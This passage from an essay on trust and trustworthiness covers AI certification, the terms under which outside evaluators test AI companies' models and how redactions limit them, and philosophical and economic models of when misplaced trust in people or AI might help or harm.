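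The score is easy to read, but it measures only openness, so a garage that publishes everything about its poor work would score well. Even with full disclosure about training data, most users wouldn't know how often a model succeeds at their task, though the disclosure could help an expert predict where the model will fail.

Certification labels are easy to read. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people and found that a label made them more willing to trust and use AI. The survey didn't test whether labels helped them tell good systems from bad ones. Whether labels help with this depends on how strictly the certifier checks the systems.

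A label can mislead people when the certifier's checks are lax. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a seal of approval from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. This was apparently because untrustworthy sites had more reason to seek a seal. A rival certifier with somewhat stricter rules did better. Visitors who trusted a site more because of its TRUSTe seal mistook a bad sign for a good one, like the participants who were reassured by the reversed AI's high confidence.

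### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can look at evidence that the public can't see or couldn't follow, an arrangement Nguyen's argument supports. AI companies have used such evaluators for some time but tightly controlled what the evaluators published. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about it.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR what it called employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators would see it and publish their reasoned conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto those conclusions. It can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes'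 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Two of them have described their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further conditions from Apollo Research.

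| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Six people with employee-like access | Six people for four months, within agreed limits | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company may have redacted | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
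| Other limits on publication | None described | Nothing learned from talking to staff, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator may tell readers | Whether findings depended heavily on redacted evidence | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

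In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff. She argues that employees tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these arrangements, for which no standards exist yet.

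An evaluator's right to publish bad results matters a good deal to readers. Suppose half of all models are safe, and evaluators pass 90 per cent of the safe ones and 30 per cent of the unsafe ones. A reader should put the chance that a model is safe at 0.75 if she sees a pass and about 0.13 if she sees a fail. If the company can block a fail and she never learns that a test took place, her estimate stays at 0.50. The ban on publishing results about internal models could have this effect. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but an unfavourable result about an internal model won't reach the public.

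Companies can also avoid bad news by choosing who tests their models. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute.

Evaluators have nevertheless given the public some cues it can understand. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, but found Anthropic's published evidence inadequate to establish it. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing response as a negative one. Someone who had believed the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone would have had well-grounded trust without much justification.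 They could learn this from METR's summary without understanding the survey.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic also improved on a true but misleading statement. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A reader who guessed 1.5 from the public wording would have been well below Anthropic's own estimate.

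But Anthropic's redactions mean that readers have to take most of that assessment on trust. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR had been able to state that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redactions were important to its conclusions. A reader who compares this with METR's statement about the November redactions can tell that the November conclusions deserve less confidence.

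She may also read too much into METR's involvement. METR had to explain in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it never meant to claim it had audited anything, because some people thought it had. Companies benefit from this kind of confusion. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists fostering trust, checking the company's safety claims and finding blind spots among the purposes of outside testing. By O'Neill's standard, only the last two are good aims in themselves, since a careless evaluator could foster trust just as well.

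On 4 December 2026 White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give a committee of British MPs the unredacted November report, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the evidence but no reason to refuse to show it to MPs in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. If Anthropic agrees, members of the public still won't see the evidence, but they will have a second assessment of it from people neither Anthropic nor METR chose.

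## Is a gap between trust and trustworthiness always a mistake?

Showing people more evidence makes sense if their trust ought to follow it. Some philosophers doubt that trust works this way, because a mother who demands proof before she believes her son hardly seems to trust him. Some psychologists have argued that evolution can favour mistaken beliefs when one kind of error does much more harm than another. If either group is right, a person could sometimes be better off with a gap between trust and trustworthiness.

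### Loyalty and evidence

The philosophers Judith Baker and Karen Jones have observed that people resist evidence against those they trust. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who trusts her brother not to harm anyone resists any evidence that he has harmed someone.

Some of this resistance is good reasoning from a strong prior. Suppose the police find evidence that is ten times as likely if the brother is guilty as if he is innocent. A stranger who started at even odds should now give him a 9 per cent chance of being innocent. If his sister started at 95 per cent, she should still be at 66 per cent. She has known him all her life, though the stranger may think she is blinded by loyalty. She makes a mistake only if she doesn't change her estimate at all in response to the new evidence.

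Baker goes further, since she thinks trusting a friend can require ignoring the evidence against him. One defence is that trust can be rational because of what it achieves. The sister may need to trust her brother for them to stay close, and a patient in an emergency room may stay calmer if she trusts the doctor. Philosophers call this end-directed rationality, and distinguish it from truth-directed rationality, which depends on evidence that the trustee is trustworthy. The patient's calm is not evidence that the doctor is competent, because she benefits from it even if he isn't.

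Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, argues that nobody can fully trust someone for reasons of this kind. Her example is a drama class exercise in which a group spins a student round until she is disoriented, and she then falls backwards for them to catch her. If the student concludes that they will catch her, she can dismiss any remaining fear as irrational. Hieronymi calls this full-fledged trust. The student may instead remain unsure but let herself fall because it would be good for the group. Her fear is then reasonable, and she has decided only that the risk is worth taking. Hieronymi calls this entrusting.

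Full-fledged trust includes a belief, and people can't believe something just because believing it would be useful. So the more someone has to remind herself how valuable trust is, the less she trusts. In Hieronymi's example, a man turns up for dinner as agreed and learns that his friend doubted he would come. He may be more hurt by her doubt than impressed that she came anyway. An accused friend who asks to be trusted wants people to believe he is innocent, not just to treat him as if he were.

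The philosopher Richard Holton, whom Hieronymi is answering, thinks the person in the circle can decide to trust the others without believing that they will catch her. Jones also denies that trust requires belief, and describes trust as a kind of optimism. They disagree with Hieronymi partly about which attitude to call "trust", and she accepts that people ordinarily use the word for both. Her distinction is useful whichever attitude gets the name, because entrusting doesn't require a false belief. Someone can correctly believe there is a 50 per cent chance that the group will catch her and still let herself fall.

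### Trust that changes the trustee

Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car, half expecting him to misuse it but hoping that being trusted will make him more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. McGeer defends it in *Trust, hope and empowerment* (2008), an argument summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She thinks trust is at its most substantial when the evidence doesn't support it. The parents' hope can change how the teenager sees himself, and if he is likely to respond well, their trust is rational in the truth-directed sense too. The gap would then close because he became more trustworthy, without his parents having to trust him less.

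Whether a gap between trust and trustworthiness is a mistake depends on how the trustee responds to being trusted. Suppose three trustees can each tell how much people trust them, and each would succeed half the time if nobody trusted him. For every 0.1 increase in trust, the first trustee's success rate rises by 0.03, the second's stays the same, and the third's falls by 0.03 because he takes advantage of the trust.

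| Trustee | Success rate if people put it at 0.5 | Gap | Success rate if they put it at 0.9 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tries to deserve the trust | 0.65 | −0.15 | 0.77 | +0.13 |
| Doesn't respond | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| Takes advantage | 0.35 | +0.15 | 0.23 | +0.67 |

High trust improves the first trustee's conduct, but not enough to fully justify that trust. Only a belief of 0.71 would come exactly true. More trust makes the third trustee behave worse and widens the gap. Some people behave like the third trustee. In Goeschl and Jarke's trust game, more trustees cheated once they realised that their partners were checking less often.

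A trustee also has to know that someone is counting on him, and his motive for responding matters. The philosopher Philip Pettit suggested that people live up to trust because they want others to think well of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, McGeer considers this too fragile a basis for trust, because people will refuse to cooperate once they see the trust as manipulation.

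McGeer's argument doesn't apply to a simple machine, since believing in a satnav won't make it find a better route. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones thinks people can only rely on machinery but could trust an artificial agent. McGeer's argument would cover such an agent only if being trusted made it behave better.

Even the teenager's parents don't need to overestimate him, because they can hope he will return the car safely while thinking it only 50 per cent likely. With the usual stakes of B = 2 and L = 3, lending him the car at those odds loses 0.5 on average. But if being trusted once raises his chance of returning it safely to 75 per cent, each later loan gains 0.75 on average, so one later loan more than makes up for the first. They could also buy extra insurance, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as a precaution compatible with trust. If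 insurance cuts their possible loss from 3 to 1, even the first loan gains 0.5 on average, minus the premium.

Hieronymi might say that the teenager can still complain that his parents don't fully trust him. McGeer thinks he could welcome their hope instead. Which of them is right about a particular teenager depends on his psychology, so the parents still need evidence, but of how he responds to trust rather than of how he has driven in the past.

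### Reasons a trustor can't state

Suppose the driver who has dealt with garages for thirty years trusts an honest mechanic on a hunch, and her hunches are usually right. A second driver trusts him because he shares her accent, but she doesn't realise this is why.

Both drivers' trust is well-grounded. Externalists would call only the first driver's trust justified, while internalists would call neither driver's trust justified, because neither can give good reasons for it.

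Annette Baier and others object to internalism on the grounds that people's reasons for trusting, such as details of body language, may be too many or too subtle to list. An internalist view like Hardin's also requires a rational trustor to stay open to evidence against the trustee, so she may never trust anyone completely. And checking whether trust is warranted can end it. If someone trusts a friend to drive straight home but secretly follows him to make sure, she has arguably stopped trusting him.

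Externalism allows for hunches but doesn't require people to examine them. This is a serious weakness when distrust comes from prejudice. Some philosophers recommend "humble trust", which means questioning any distrust that matches an oppressive stereotype and trying to correct it. An employer who is uneasy about an applicant can't do this if she never asks where the unease comes from.

The externalist test is more relevant to the gap, because a reliable process produces smaller gaps over many cases even if nobody can explain it. But the two drivers can't tell by introspection whose hunches are reliable. If they wrote down their first impressions of twenty garages and later compared them with the results, the first driver would gain a reason she could state.

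### Caution without a false belief

A false belief might also be useful if it prevented serious mistakes. This idea comes from error management theory, which the psychologists Martie Haselton, David Buss and Daniel Nettle developed. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, explain it with a winnower, a machine that blows chaff away from wheat. If losing wheat is worse than keeping some chaff, the farmer should turn the blower down, even though the machine will then make more errors in total.

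People should do the same when one error is worse than the other. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) describes a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of winning $10,000 and a 99 per cent chance of losing $1. Someone who accepts it will almost certainly lose a dollar, but the average gain is $99.01. She knows the odds, so her choice involves no false belief.

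McKay and Efferson think earlier accounts of the theory often confused biased behaviour with biased belief. A driver who turns away most mechanics for a brake repair, including many good ones, may have a high trust threshold rather than a pessimistic view of mechanics. If she would lose as much from a botched repair as she would gain from a good one, she should refuse when the chance of a botched repair is above 50 per cent. If she would lose twice as much, the figure is 33 per cent, and if she would lose 19 times as much, it is 5 per cent. Much of the drop comes from the initial doubling of the loss.

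She could make the same choices by distorting her estimate. *Mice Managing Mistakes* gives the example of a mouse deciding whether to jump. It can compare the expected gains and losses, or it can inflate its estimate of success and jump whenever the inflated figure is above 50 per cent. With the right amount of inflation, it makes the same jumps either way.

The two methods can lead to different decisions when the stakes change. The driver who put her mechanic's chance of doing a job properly at 0.80 could sensibly refuse the brake repair, where her threshold is 0.95, and still let him replace her wiper blades, where it is 0.2. She could also refuse the brake repair by using a threshold of 0.5 and multiplying the odds of success by 2/38, which lowers her estimate from 0.80 to 0.17. But if she still believes 0.17 when she needs wiper blades, her estimate is below the 0.2 threshold, so she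 turns him away and misses an average gain of 1.5.

McKay and Efferson conclude that a biased belief can benefit people only if something prevents them from having an accurate one. For example, it is safer to expect an approaching object too early than too late, but it is best to know when it will arrive and prepare in time. Accurate beliefs might require too much brainpower, but McKay and Efferson leave that question to others.

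Efferson and colleagues then modelled and tested both explanations. In their experiment, unequal costs affected people's choices, but a prompt meant to activate an evolved bias had no detectable effect. In their model, biased people's beliefs often still moved towards the truth unless the bias was strong. This is some evidence that cautious behaviour usually comes from unequal costs, though the experiment tested only one bias with one prompt.

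Other people's judgment may also reduce the need for caution. In a simulation in *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups*, individuals and small groups did best when they were biased towards avoiding the more harmful error, but large cooperative groups did best with almost no bias, because they made fewer errors of either kind.

Trusting too little can be a worse mistake than trusting too much. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), which studied how people judge the senders of messages that AI might have written, suggests that people may give senders the benefit of the doubt because a false accusation does more social harm than being naive. If so, a reader who treats a sender as honest may not believe that the sender is honest.

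### When a worker underestimates an AI

Someone's false belief can also benefit another person. Two theoretical models of work with AI show how, although no one has tested either by giving people different beliefs and measuring what they do.

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. They assume the worker does whatever is best for himself given his beliefs. If he catches an error, he redoes the task from scratch. The institution that employs him has more to gain or lose from the outcome than he does, and it counts only part of his effort.

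In their illustrations, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12. The institution also counts 30 per cent of the worker's effort. The table applies these figures to three workers and shows the average value of the work to the institution. Doing the task alone takes 1.8 in effort for the slow worker and 1 for the quick ones.

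| Worker | Believes the AI succeeds 60% of the time | Believes 65%, the truth | Believes 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow, can't spot the AI's errors | Works alone: 6.96 | Delegates: 4.90 | Delegates: 4.90 |
| Quick, can't spot the AI's errors | Works alone: 7.20 | Works alone: 7.20 | Delegates: 4.90 |
| Quick, can spot many of its errors | Works alone: 7.20 | Delegates and checks: 7.69 | Delegates and checks less: 7.43 |

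Pessimism about the AI helps the institution by keeping the slow worker from delegating a task that he can't check, but it also keeps the third worker from using the AI well. Huang and colleagues find the same pattern across their model. Underestimating the AI reduces both its harm and its benefit, and overestimating it makes harmful delegation more common.

The slow worker's pessimism doesn't help him, though, because delegating is worth 3.1 to him and working alone only 2.7. His false belief happens to correct a conflict of interest between him and his employer. If the employer knew that he couldn't spot the AI's errors, it could get the same result by telling him not to use the AI, and he wouldn't need to hold a false belief.

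Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to real records, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7 per cent of cases when working alone and 39.5 per cent when using an AI, but took about a third less time with the AI. Huang and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a test of the model.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, ask what happens as the AI gets better. Their worker has a fixed number of hours and wants to complete as many successful projects as possible. Each project takes a fixed time to set up, then the AI attempts it, and the worker spends t hours reviewing the result. If the AI fails on its own with probability e^(−αs), the project succeeds with probability

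1 − e^(−αs − t)

Here s is the AI's scale, which the worker knows, and α is how well scale turns into success, which she may misjudge. In the model, all projects are alike and the worker doesn't learn from her results.

Suppose she has 100 hours and each project takes an hour to set up. The table shows how many projects succeed if her belief about the AI is accurate, if she reviews its work as though it were useless, and if she overestimates α about threefold.

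| The AI's success rate on its own | Accurate belief | Thinks the AI is useless | Overestimates the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 11% | 33.6 | 33.3 | 32.0 (believes 29%) |
| 20% | 35.6 | 34.7 | 20.0 (believes 50%) |
| 50% | 50.0 | 39.2 | 50.0 (believes 88%) |

When the AI's success rate rises from 11 to 20 per cent, the overconfident worker stops reviewing altogether and completes fewer successful projects than she would without AI. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox. The pessimist always benefits from a better AI, but less than she could. Once the AI succeeds half the time, reviewing isn't worth the hours even for a worker who knows the true success rate, so overconfidence no longer reduces the number of successful projects, but pessimism reduces it a lot.

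In this model, too, a false belief never helps the worker but can help her employer. The firm pays for the AI on every project, so it would like her to take on fewer projects and review them more carefully. Suppose the AI succeeds half the time and costs a tenth of what a successful project earns. If the worker's belief about the AI is accurate, the firm makes the equivalent of 40.0 successful projects after paying for the AI. If she thinks the AI succeeds only 44 per cent of the time, she reviews each project for about 12 minutes, and the firm makes 40.9, although the number of successful projects falls from 50.0 to 49.2. If she thinks the AI is useless, the firm makes only 34.5.

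The firm could get the same 12 minutes of review from a worker with accurate beliefs by charging her for the AI, if a success is worth as much to her as to the firm. As with the driver's brakes, changing the loss from an error can have the same effect as a false belief. Qi and Wang warn that workers may stop using an expensive AI if they must pay too much of its cost.

They expect misjudgments to last because AI systems keep changing, their performance varies between tasks, and feedback is often selective. But a pessimist who reviews the AI's work carefully should notice how often it is right. An overconfident worker who has stopped reviewing may miss the AI's errors, so overconfidence, which harms the firm, may last longer than the pessimism that helps it.
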